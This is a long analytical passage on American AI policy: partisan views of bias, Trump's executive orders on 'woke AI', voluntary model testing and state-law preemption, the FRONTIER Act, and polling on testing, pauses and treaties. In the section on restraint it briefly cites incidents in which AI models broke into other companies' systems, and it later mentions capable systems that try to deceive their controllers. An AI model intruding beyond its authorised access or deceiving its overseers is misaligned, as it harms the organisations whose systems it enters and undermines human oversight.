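Democratic officials who talk about biased AI usually mean discrimination against groups that civil-rights law protects. Republican officials more often mean political slant, such as a chatbot that gives liberal answers or refuses conservative requests. Similar shares of voters in each party picked "bias, errors or unfair treatment" from Narrative Strategies' list of concerns, but they may have been thinking of different problems.

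Discrimination can arise without anyone intending it. A hiring program that learns from a company's past decisions may copy the preferences of the managers who made them. Removing race from the data doesn't necessarily help, because a postal code or a school can indicate a person's race. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral rule harms one group more than others.

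An auditor might look for disparate impact using a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Suppose a program passes 60 of every 100 white applicants and 42 of every 100 Black applicants. The pass rate for Black applicants is then 70% of the rate for white applicants. Because this is below the rule's 80% threshold, the auditor would treat it as a warning sign and ask whether the program's criteria were necessary for the job. The employer might be able to show that they were, so the ratio alone doesn't prove a violation.

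Political slant is harder to measure because many political questions have no agreed neutral answer. The best-known case of alleged slant was in February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced racially diverse images of historical figures who had been white, including America's founders. Google's engineers had tried to keep Gemini from showing mostly white people by default, but they overcorrected. Google apologized and suspended Gemini's generation of images of people. Many Republicans saw the engineers' adjustment as adding bias, though a Democrat might say it reduced bias.

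### Trump's orders and the state rules

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to keep out. A developer can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing the instructions and standards behind its model.

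The order covers only federal purchases, so private customers can still use any model. On paper, this fits Trump's preference for light regulation. But developers usually sell much the same model to everyone, so a condition on government contracts can affect what the public gets. An official also has to decide what counts as neutral. In the Maryland survey, 73% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats found that power worrying when the argument concerned government tests.

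The administration's dispute with the states is about discrimination law. Colorado's Democratic-controlled legislature passed the most ambitious state measure in 2024 but later postponed its start date. As passed, the law required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions, including those on jobs, housing, loans and health care. The definition covered unlawful disparate impact as well as unequal treatment. The law also required companies using AI for these decisions to assess its effects and give people a way to appeal.

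In December 2025, Trump signed another order, mainly about preempting state AI laws, and singled out Colorado's. He argued that a ban on disparate impact could force models to produce false results to protect certain groups.

That argument has some force. If two groups differ in how often they repay loans, accurate predictions will produce different approval rates, and a lender could equalize them only by departing from the predictions. But Colorado's law covered *unlawful* differences and required reasonable care, so it didn't demand equal results. The objection is also weaker when the data are wrong. For example, a program trained on arrest records predicts where police make arrests, which may differ from where people commit crimes.

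Texas chose the approach that Republicans generally prefer. Its 2025 AI law bans developing or using AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and disparate impact alone isn't enough to prove that intent. The hiring program in the example above could break Colorado's law if the employer had no good reason for its criteria and hadn't taken care to check them. It would be legal under the Texas law unless someone had meant to exclude Black applicants, although other civil-rights laws might still apply.

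The two kinds of bias mostly concern different products. A government could check hiring software for discrimination and also buy politically neutral chatbots. A joint bill is difficult because each party distrusts the other's remedy. Many Republicans expect anti-discrimination rules to bring in liberal ideas about equity, while many Democrats expect a campaign against "woke AI" to discourage companies from correcting real discrimination. The issue also makes privacy bills harder to pass. Fitzgerald (2026) argues in *America needs a strong privacy law. The SECURE Data Act isn't it* that a privacy law must also limit harmful discrimination. Such limits were among the provisions the 2024 draft lost.

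### What users want from AI output

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a March 2024 survey of 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans from online panels on how AI companies should adjust what their systems produce. Everyone answered the same questions, so the survey was not an experiment.

Respondents rated how important four features were to them when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). One feature was efforts to reduce bias and ensure "fairness and equity" across groups of people. Another was AI that encourages positive values and portrays "an aspirational view of society". The distinction matters for cases like Gemini's because someone can want AI to correct distorted data without wanting it to show the world as it ought to be.

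| Average importance (1–7) | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Preventing harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Portraying an aspirational society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Americans rated reducing bias almost as highly as preventing harmful content, and were much cooler toward aspirational portrayals.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch compared people who were alike in ideology, age, gender, education, AI use and support for free speech to find out whether party mattered. With both countries combined, supporters of the Democrats or the German Greens rated reducing bias 0.21 points higher than other people did. Most of that difference came from Germany. Among Americans alone, Democrats rated it 0.05 points higher, which is indistinguishable from zero.

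In the United States, respondents rated reducing bias 0.11 points lower for each step toward the conservative end of a seven-point ideology scale. The 0.05-point gap between Democrats and Republicans holds ideology constant, so it understates how far typical members of the parties differ. A liberal Democrat at 2 on the scale and a conservative Republican at 6 would be about half a point apart (4 × 0.11, plus 0.05). Women rated reducing bias higher than men did, also by about half a point.

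On aspirational portrayals, American Democrats gave ratings 0.26 points higher than other people with the same ideology. This fits the idea that party divides people more when AI promotes values than when it corrects errors. The evidence is weak, though, because the result is barely statistically significant and is one of four that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch examined.

The American survey took place about a week after Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people, so some respondents may have taken "bias" to mean political slant. The questions were also about choosing a service, not about what government should do. A conservative who wants a fair chatbot may prefer to switch to another company's product rather than have Colorado or the White House define fairness.

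## National security, model testing and competition with China

Polls on AI and national security often conflate testing models with slowing their development. A voter can want the government to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and still want American companies to build these models as fast as possible. Majorities of both parties favored testing in every wording the AI Policy Institute tried in June 2026. The parties divide over working with other countries, at least when respondents must choose between cooperating and acting alone.

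### The executive order of June 2, 2026

An AI model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital fix its systems or help a criminal break into them. Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about this problem. It told agencies to strengthen their own defenses within 30 days. It also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could voluntarily work together to find and patch flaws.

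The part about new models sets out a voluntary process:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask about a model they are still building.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
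4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The order doesn't require developers to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). It also doesn't let officials block a release, whatever they find. Officials can warn a developer about a danger, but the warning helps only if the developer acts on it.

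The definition of a covered model is also narrow, because it is based only on hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered. Another office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, looks at both dangers. According to the consulting firm EY, the administration announced on May 5 that several leading developers had agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. The June order therefore partly formalized what companies were already doing.

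Some officials had earlier seemed to want stricter rules, comparing the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before anyone can sell them. But Tech Policy Press noted that both the draft Trump shelved in May and the order he signed rule out mandatory approval. White House officials and companies had still worried that the draft would hold back innovation, according to EY.

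It is hard to judge how well the process works. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that the administration had finished the detailed framework by August 3, but the official who confirmed this wouldn't describe it. The White House still hadn't published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There may be good reason to keep a hacking benchmark secret, since it could show attackers what to try. That reason applies less to the rest of the framework, such as what developers have agreed to do when a test goes badly. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued for decisions based on "verifiable evidence" instead of "institutional faith".

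### Proposals that go beyond the order

Members of both parties want to make testing compulsory. Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require it before deployment, while Sanders and Casar would also halt development of advanced AI until a new agency had rules in place. New York and California, where Democrats control the legislatures, have passed their own laws on frontier models (Pillsbury, 2026). Pillsbury, a law firm, also described a bipartisan discussion draft, released in early June, that would create a federal AI framework and temporarily override some state laws.

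The administration has stayed with voluntary cooperation. At the September summit where AI companies signed Trump's accord, the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Smaller proposals could pass without settling that dispute. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from Republican Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa and Democratic Senator Chris Coons of Delaware, would protect employees of AI companies who report safety risks to the government. These protections matter more under a voluntary system, where officials can't demand information and depend on people inside the companies to volunteer it. Another proposal would establish CAISI by law, so that a future president couldn't abolish it without Congress.

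### How wording changes support for testing

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on June 10 and 11. The institute campaigns for stricter rules on advanced AI, and it drew its sample from volunteer web panels. It asked about testing in several ways, and most of the questions gave an argument for each side.

| What the question offered | Democrats | Republicans |
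|---|---|---|
| **Support or oppose** | | |
| Testing by government experts, under the current arrangement with companies | 56% | 65% |
| A formal safety review that White House officials are considering | 64% | 66% |
| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 72% | 72% |
| **Choose between two approaches** | | |
| A formal review process, not "light-touch oversight" | 76% | 64% |
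| Required review, not voluntary review | 70% | 62% |
| Government-led safety standards, not company-led | 67% | 61% |

Democrats and Republicans supported the bill at the same rate but were 12 points apart on the formal review process. One reason is that the question about the review process offered an alternative, "light-touch oversight", in which the government would rely mostly on companies to test their own models and would step in mainly after something went wrong. Twenty-four percent of Republicans chose that, compared with 15% of Democrats. The question about the bill offered no alternative, so a Republican who liked both mandatory tests and light oversight could support the bill.

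The proposals also differ in who does the testing. Under the bill, companies would run the tests themselves, which may reassure people who distrust federal officials. The question about the bill also included supporters' claim that it would "stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology", an argument likely to appeal to Republicans who worry about China. The question about the review process instead included a comparison to the approval of new drugs.

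Republicans answered the two questions about formal review almost identically. Sixty-six percent supported it in the support-or-oppose question, and 64% chose it over light-touch oversight. Among Democrats, the figures were 64% and 76%, so they account for most of the gap. The wording may explain the Democratic difference, because the support-or-oppose question said "White House officials" were considering the review, which in June 2026 meant Trump's officials, while the other question mentioned only "officials". Democratic support was lowest, at 56%, for testing that the administration had already arranged with companies. Some Democrats may have been reacting to an elite cue (a signal about which party's leaders are behind a policy) rather than to the testing itself.

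The survey can't prove this, because the questions' wordings differ in several ways and the groups were small. The institute counted only people who called themselves Democrats (about 350) or Republicans (about 340). Its published margin of error of 4.2 points for the whole sample implies a design effect of about 1.85, which gives the 12-point gap a margin of about 9 points. The zero gap on the bill is just as uncertain, so part of the difference between the two questions could be due to chance.

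Voters in both parties preferred mandatory review to the voluntary review Trump had ordered a week earlier, which only 24% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats chose. The institute's question about White House officials was already out of date because Trump had signed the order by then. Most voters in both parties also supported the smaller proposals. The whistleblower bill had the support of 68% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans, and 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans wanted to establish CAISI by law.

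A poll with a better sample also suggests support for rules, though it is less relevant to testing. In May, Fox News (2026) polled a random sample of 1,002 registered voters. Eighty-three percent of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. But slightly more voters said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI (54%) than said the same of the federal government (51%). Many people apparently want both to do a lot, a view compatible with Hawley's bill and, for some of them, with Trump's voluntary order.

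### A new federal agency

Majorities of both parties also want a new federal agency for AI, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026). Between May 27 and June 25, University of Maryland researchers surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts. Across these states and districts, support ranged from 76% to 89% among Democrats and from 66% to 85% among Republicans. In a national survey in February, the figures were 85% and 79%.

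The samples came from volunteer web panels, and some districts had only about 400 respondents. Far fewer of those would be Republicans, so the lowest and highest figures are probably due in part to chance. The consistency across dozens of places is more informative than the result from any one place, particularly for members of Congress who might worry that their own district is an exception.

The question was easy to agree with. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026), respondents read that the agency would monitor new AI programs, try to anticipate problems, define best practices, make recommendations and enforce regulations. They didn't read about its cost, any argument against it or the option of using existing agencies. The Maryland team's 2025 survey included arguments on both sides, but this one didn't.

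The AI Policy Institute's question about CAISI gives a rough idea of how much objections might reduce support. Respondents read that establishing the office by law could create "unnecessary bureaucracy" and give government too much influence over the industry. About two-thirds of each party supported the idea, well below the national figures for a new agency. The comparison is loose, because CAISI already exists and evaluates models without regulating them, and the institute polled likely voters instead of all adults. Two-thirds support also leaves a lot of room for disagreement about details. MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports a similar figure from a Harvard Harris poll, in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

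None of this measures support for the agency Sanders and Casar propose, which would have the power to stop a company from developing a model. Someone who likes the idea of an office that anticipates problems may not want it to have that power.

### Slowing down

Support for halting AI development depends heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute described a ban on building systems more powerful than those that already existed, lasting until research showed that stronger systems would be safe. It then paired the ban with different alternatives.

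| Choice | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban or no regulation** | | |
| Ban | 73% | 56% |
| No regulation | 11% | 24% |
| **Ban or safety requirements** | | |
| Ban | 26% | 18% |
| Safety requirements | 64% | 69% |

The lower half of the table is closer to the choice in Congress, where mandatory testing is also an option. Sanders's opponents could cite it as evidence that hardly anyone wants a ban. The upper half, which Sanders could cite as evidence of a bipartisan majority for a ban, shows that most Republicans in the survey would accept a temporary ban if the alternative were no rules at all.

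Neither choice mentioned China, but Politico's September 2026 poll did ask about falling behind other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether slowing down was acceptable if it might mean losing the lead. Many respondents, particularly Trump's voters, also prioritized staying ahead of countries such as China.

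People can fear extinction and still oppose slowing down without contradicting themselves. A "real possibility" could mean a 1% chance to one person and a 40% chance to another. Someone might also think that an American slowdown would give up the lead without removing the danger, because Chinese companies would build the same dangerous system a little later.

In Politico's May poll, a majority of Trump voters outside his MAGA movement chose safety over beating China. At least 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio, which Trump won in 2024, backed AI safety measures over winning the AI race, according to *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026). AP-NORC found that Republicans place more weight on competition than Democrats do, but that doesn't mean most Republicans oppose safety rules.

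More than a third of Americans in a Pew survey published in July saw China, not the United States, as the world leader in AI (Seth, 2026, *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*). People who believe this could want the United States to move faster to catch up, or could conclude that it needs an agreement with China because it can't control the technology alone.

### Keeping technology from rivals

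Republicans support AI rules more than Democrats do on some national security questions. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported limiting the sale and sharing of AI software and hardware with countries such as China and Russia. The 11-point gap is barely larger than its margin of error. Similar majorities, 71% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats, wanted to require companies to protect advanced models against foreign theft, even after reading that this could be costly and slow development.

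These policies restrict American companies, which lose customers or spend more on security. When the institute asked people to choose between keeping powerful AI out of enemies' hands and letting developers innovate freely, only 15% of each party chose free innovation. The White House would probably reject that choice, since it argues that the country stays ahead by letting companies innovate freely. But the answers suggest that the argument about China persuades Republican voters more than a general dislike of regulation does. A senator who presented mandatory testing as protection against foreign misuse of American models might therefore win over people who would oppose it as a consumer-safety measure.

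### Working with other countries

The gap between the parties on international cooperation ranges from 4 points to about 20, depending on the question. The table compares questions from Maryland (February), the AI Policy Institute (June) and Fox News (May).

| What the question offered | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| An international treaty to regulate large-scale AI, with no arguments given | 82% | 78% |
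| Shared safety standards, with arguments for and against | 55% | 49% |
| Coordinating with other countries instead of acting independently | About 60% | About 40% |

The results vary partly because Maryland surveyed adults, Fox News surveyed registered voters and the AI Policy Institute surveyed likely voters. Differences that large probably also reflect the questions. The institute told people that agreements could give foreign governments influence over American companies and slow progress while China carried on "without restrictions". Support in both parties was nearly 30 points lower than in the Maryland survey, so these objections may well have bothered Democrats about as much as Republicans. Even after hearing them, only 33% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats opposed shared standards, and those who neither supported nor opposed the standards were not sure.

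Fox News asked voters to choose between international coordination and acting independently. They favored coordination by 51% to 49%, with six in ten Democrats choosing coordination and six in ten Republicans choosing independence. Acting independently may appeal to Republicans because of national sovereignty, regardless of their views on AI. The institute, by contrast, compared its shared standards to existing agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, and its argument in favor mentioned "allies".

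Fox's result is the best evidence of a real party difference because it comes from a random sample and the gap is too large to be chance. But "other countries" could mean allies such as Britain and Japan, or China. Republicans who want to act alone may be refusing to cooperate with a rival, and some might share test results with an ally. In early October, Trump himself rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

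### A treaty on autonomous weapons

Republicans are much more willing to accept an international agreement when it covers weapons that use AI to choose when to fire. In the Maryland survey of summer 2025, 77% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans wanted the United States to work toward a treaty banning such weapons. Respondents had read arguments on both sides, and the Program for Public Consultation had told them that a United Nations agency would monitor and enforce the ban. Support was 71% even in the most Republican states. In the February 2026 survey, which gave no arguments and didn't mention the UN, 82% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans were in favor.

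A ban on autonomous weapons is further from government policy than most popular AI proposals. The Defense Department has been developing these weapons since 2023, when Biden was president, through a program called Replicator. More than a hundred countries support a ban, but the United States, Russia, Britain, India, South Korea and Israel do not.

Republicans probably answered the treaty question differently from Fox's partly because the treaty would ban only one kind of weapon, leaving American companies free to compete over everything else in AI. A treaty would also bind rivals, while Fox's wording left open whether coordination would constrain any country but the United States. Republicans who accept enforcement by a UN agency can't object to international rules on principle. In the Fox poll, they were probably more concerned about what the United States would give up and whether other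 countries would do the same.

A ban would be difficult to enforce. A drone that waits for a human to approve each shot can be physically identical to one that doesn't, differing only in its software. An inspector who saw the first kind could not be sure that its owner wouldn't switch it to the second in wartime. The survey measured support for a treaty that works, and people might feel differently about one that their own country obeyed and its enemies secretly broke.

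### The case for speed

At the launch of the AI Action Plan in July 2025, Trump promised to "do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". Sacks said there was "a global competition now to lead" and that the administration wanted to win it, CIO Dive reported. In May 2026 Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", according to Newsday.

The argument is that AI will determine which countries have the best cyber defenses, the strongest armies and the most productive companies. When a dangerous ability is coming anyway, Americans are safer if their own government and companies have it first and can prepare. A pause that only the United States observed would give this advantage to a government that doesn't have Americans' interests at heart. People who hold this view can still believe that AI is capable of harm. Trump's June order acknowledges that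 advanced models "introduce new national security considerations" and responds by giving defenders early access.

This is a much better argument against a long pause than against mandatory testing. A mandatory 30-day check would take no more time than the voluntary one if every developer took part in both. Supporters of speed can reply that mandates tend to grow, and that officials who can delay a release for 30 days will soon want 90, or a veto. Some officials' earlier talk of an "FDA for AI" gives supporters of speed some reason to worry, but Congress could address that concern by writing a limit into the law.

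### The case for restraint

People who want to slow AI development think being able to control a dangerous system matters more than who builds it. In their view, a country gains nothing by finishing first if nobody can control the system. Sanders and Casar cite the incidents in which models broke into other companies' systems as evidence that American developers are already losing control. On this view, a faster race leaves less time to fix the problem and gives every company an excuse to skip tests.

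Supporters of international rules argue that a model released in one country can help someone plan an attack in another, and that a company can move if it finds one country's rules too strict. They want governments to agree on common standards because, as the AI Policy Institute's question put it, these risks "don’t stop at national borders". Supporting common standards doesn't require trusting China. Sanders and Casar, for example, would combine negotiations with export controls to stop other countries from building what the United States had banned.

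Getting China to agree to the ban would be difficult. If China refused, Americans could still be exposed to the same dangerous system, built by someone else. Defenders of restraint can argue that a delay still helps if it gives researchers time to learn how to control AI, but that depends on how long the delay lasts and whether China would use the time to get ahead. Trump's refusal to work with China on safety makes an agreement unlikely while he is in office.

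On September 29, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Sanders and Casar use the same word for a system they want to outlaw, which makes the debate harder to follow. A pollster who asks whether to ban superintelligence will have to define it, or some respondents may think the question is about chatbots.

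### Evidence that could change minds

The size of the American lead over China matters much more in judging a pause than in judging a testing requirement. If the lead were six months, a 30-day test would use up at most a sixth of it, and in practice less, because a developer can keep working on its next model while officials examine the current one. A one-year pause would put the United States six months behind if China kept going at the same pace. Evidence that China was years behind should make supporters of speed less worried about a pause. If China had caught up, their case against a pause would be stronger, but the case against a 30-day test would gain little.

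Evaluators can estimate the American lead over China by giving both countries' best models the same tests and comparing when each reached a given score. This method misses models that developers keep secret. The effect of an American slowdown also depends on how Chinese companies make progress. If they rely mainly on copying American models or buying American chips, a slowdown combined with tighter security and export controls would slow them too. If they make their own advances with their own hardware, a pause would shrink the American lead more.

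Supporters of restraint who think an uncontrollable system is equally dangerous whoever has it would not change their minds if China were ahead. To them, a Chinese lead would only make an agreement more urgent. They would have better reason to reconsider if researchers could show reliably that they can control very capable systems, including ones that try to deceive them. Likewise, a serious accident that testing had failed to prevent should give supporters of speed reason to reconsider.

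Both sides should care whether one country can verify that another is keeping an agreement. Training the most advanced models takes large numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, so satellite images, power use and chip sales could help inspectors find a big data center, but would not reveal what its computers were doing. Inspectors could ask for records, but companies and armies would fear that a rival was using the inspection to steal secrets. Better training methods could also let developers produce equally capable models with fewer chips, which would make a hidden project easier.

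Governments could test whether inspectors can detect violations before signing an agreement. One country could hide a small forbidden training run in a data center and challenge another country's inspectors to find it without seeing commercial or military secrets. If inspectors repeatedly found these runs, that would answer the strongest objection to an agreement, that only the United States would obey it. Repeated failure would suggest that a treaty on AI development would depend on trusting China, which few Republicans, and probably not many Democrats, would do.

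Pollsters could measure how much this matters to voters by asking whether they would support slowing down if inspectors confirmed that China was doing the same. If most Republicans said yes, it would mean they object to the United States slowing down without China, and progress on verification could narrow the gap between the parties. If most still said no, it would mean they want the United States to stay ahead even if China slows down.

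## Federal or state rules, and whom each party trusts

Congress has passed few rules for AI, so states have written most of the binding ones. Federal preemption would override or block some or all of these state rules. Trump and Cruz want broad preemption, but Congress hasn't passed it, and Republicans in the Senate and in state governments helped stop it.

### The moratorium that failed

On May 22, 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill. Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, so supporters didn't need Democratic votes. But the Senate's Byrd Rule restricts provisions that aren't mainly about the budget. Cruz therefore changed the moratorium so that states would have to pause their AI rules to remain eligible for additional grants from a federal program that expands broadband access. The Senate's parliamentarian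 accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

Some Republicans objected to the new version because they didn't want to put internet grants at risk, and some thought their states already had valuable AI laws, Axios (2025) reported. Republican opponents also argued that the moratorium would endanger jobs, infringe on states' rights and let deepfakes spread, according to The Markup (2025). Blackburn negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the pause to five years and exempted certain state laws. She then abandoned it and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium, which the Senate voted 99–1 to do on July 1.

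Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only no vote, so Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Senators have little reason to go on record for a measure that is certain to lose, so the margin probably overstates how many opposed the idea. The coalition that formed against the provision before the vote is better evidence of Republican opposition. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, it included 17 Republican governors and the conservative Heritage Foundation, as well as the liberal Center for American Progress.

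The Senate did not reject national rules when it removed the moratorium, because the moratorium would have suspended state laws without replacing them with federal protections. Cantwell said removing it would let senators "work together nationally" on a federal framework. In the House, Guthrie promised to keep working toward preemption.

### Trump's order against state laws

After this defeat in Congress, Trump used his own powers. A president can't repeal a state law, so the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), signed on December 11, takes four indirect routes:

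1. The attorney general must set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. The Commerce Department must identify "onerous" state laws. States that have them lose access to part of the broadband money, and agencies must consider whether other grants could also depend on states not enforcing such laws.
3. The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting standard for AI models. The FTC must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".
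4. White House advisers must draft a proposal for Congress to preempt conflicting state laws.

The order's exception for child safety applies only to the proposal to Congress. Trump's advisers may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state protections for children, state rules on the state's own AI purchases, or most state rules on data center infrastructure. The exception doesn't cover lawsuits or funding, as the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?* warned. On paper, the task force could sue over a law like California's on companion chatbots, even though the advisers could not ask Congress to override it.

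The attorney general created the task force in January 2026. In April the Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination intended to promote diversity. Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled on that argument. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a new version based mainly on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

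The administration got much of what it wanted from Colorado without winning in court. The lawsuit may have contributed, but the legislature had already postponed the original law, so it might have weakened the law anyway.

In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The order suggests that because federal law bans deceiving customers, a company can't obey both laws if a state makes its model give false answers, so federal law prevails. The weak step in this argument is the claim that the state law requires false answers, because Colorado's original law required only reasonable care. The Electronic Privacy Information Center also argues that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

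### The FRONTIER Act

Congress does have that authority, and its leading proposal is bipartisan. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for advanced AI safety, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good.

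On July 23, the two sponsors and two more members from each party introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and undergo an independent audit every year. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development or release, which goes well beyond Trump's order on voluntary testing.

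In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the clause targets. States would keep their laws protecting minors, their general consumer laws and their rules for businesses that use AI. According to Trahan's office, the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June version.

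In November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it was more protective than the federal one. Suppose federal law gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and a state gave them 24. The state's deadline would stand under a federal floor, but developers could ignore it under a federal ceiling. A floor is harder to apply when a state has a shorter deadline but covers fewer kinds of incidents, because a court or an agency would have to decide whether the state law is more protective.

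By December 2026 Congress had not passed any general preemption of state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled in September. From January, a preemption bill will need the support of both a Democratic Congress and Trump.

### The arguments for each level

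As in the privacy debate, supporters of one national rule object to the cost of complying with many state rules, which Trump's order calls "50 different regulatory regimes". Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, also wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to Capitol Releases. State rules also raise a question of fairness between states, because a developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere. If California requires changes to the model, Texans get the changed version without a vote on it.

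This argument is good for rules on how companies build models, but weaker for rules on how people use them. A Colorado landlord and a Texas hospital can follow different local rules without anyone retraining a model. The FRONTIER Act makes roughly the same distinction, limiting what states may demand of developers but leaving states free to regulate users.

Defenders of state authority point out that states have acted while Congress has not. States can also try different rules and copy those that work, and a badly written state law does most of its damage in one state. State enforcement also provides some protection if federal officials lose interest. Conservatives such as DeSantis have long-standing reasons to defend states' rights. For many Democrats, the case for state authority may depend more on who governs in Washington, since most Democrats on a House committee accepted some preemption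 in the 2022 privacy bill in return for strong national protections.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the federal law would contain. Blackburn and Cantwell both opposed preemption without national protections, and both have been open to a federal framework. But if the law set only minimum standards that states could exceed, companies would still have to check 50 sets of rules for stricter requirements. Even if such a law satisfied Cantwell, it might not satisfy companies, and supporters of preemption who mainly want uniformity would have little reason to accept it.

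### What voters say about preemption

Voters opposed the 2025 moratorium, though the margin depends on the question. *New poll finds widespread bipartisan support among Americans for commonsense AI laws* (2025) reports a survey of 1,022 voters conducted that May by Common Sense Media and the polling firm Echelon Insights. Seventy percent, including 68% of Republicans, said Congress should not bar states from regulating AI because doing so could roll back protections for children and teenagers.

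That answer includes a sympathetic reason to agree with it. When the poll asked about putting a ten-year preemption provision in the budget bill, 59% of voters were opposed. Among Republicans, 50% were opposed, 31% were in favor, and about a fifth took neither side. Republican opposition was 18 points lower than on the question about children. Some Republicans may have cared more about children than about state authority, and others may have been reluctant to criticize part of Trump's budget bill. Probably fewer than two-thirds of Republicans firmly objected to preemption.

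Other polls asked instead who should regulate AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters from mid-December 2025, just after Trump signed his order. Asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten said nobody should regulate it.

In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the federal government or state governments should "take the lead" on regulating AI.

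| Who should take the lead | Democrats | Republicans | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 57% | 47% | 52% |
| State governments | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Not sure | 28% | 37% | 33% |

In Annenberg's survey, more than three times as many people chose the federal government as chose the states, while in the Fox poll slightly more chose the states than Congress. The results differ partly because Fox listed Congress and the president separately. Together they had 35%, compared with 26% for the states.

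That doesn't account for the whole difference. Among people who chose any level of government, 57% in the Fox poll chose a federal body (35 out of 61), compared with 78% in Annenberg's (52 out of 67). Fox also offered the industry as an option, and some people who would otherwise have picked the federal government may have preferred it. Others may like federal rules but dislike Congress. The wording also matters, because people who wanted both levels of government involved could easily choose the federal government to take the lead in Annenberg's survey.

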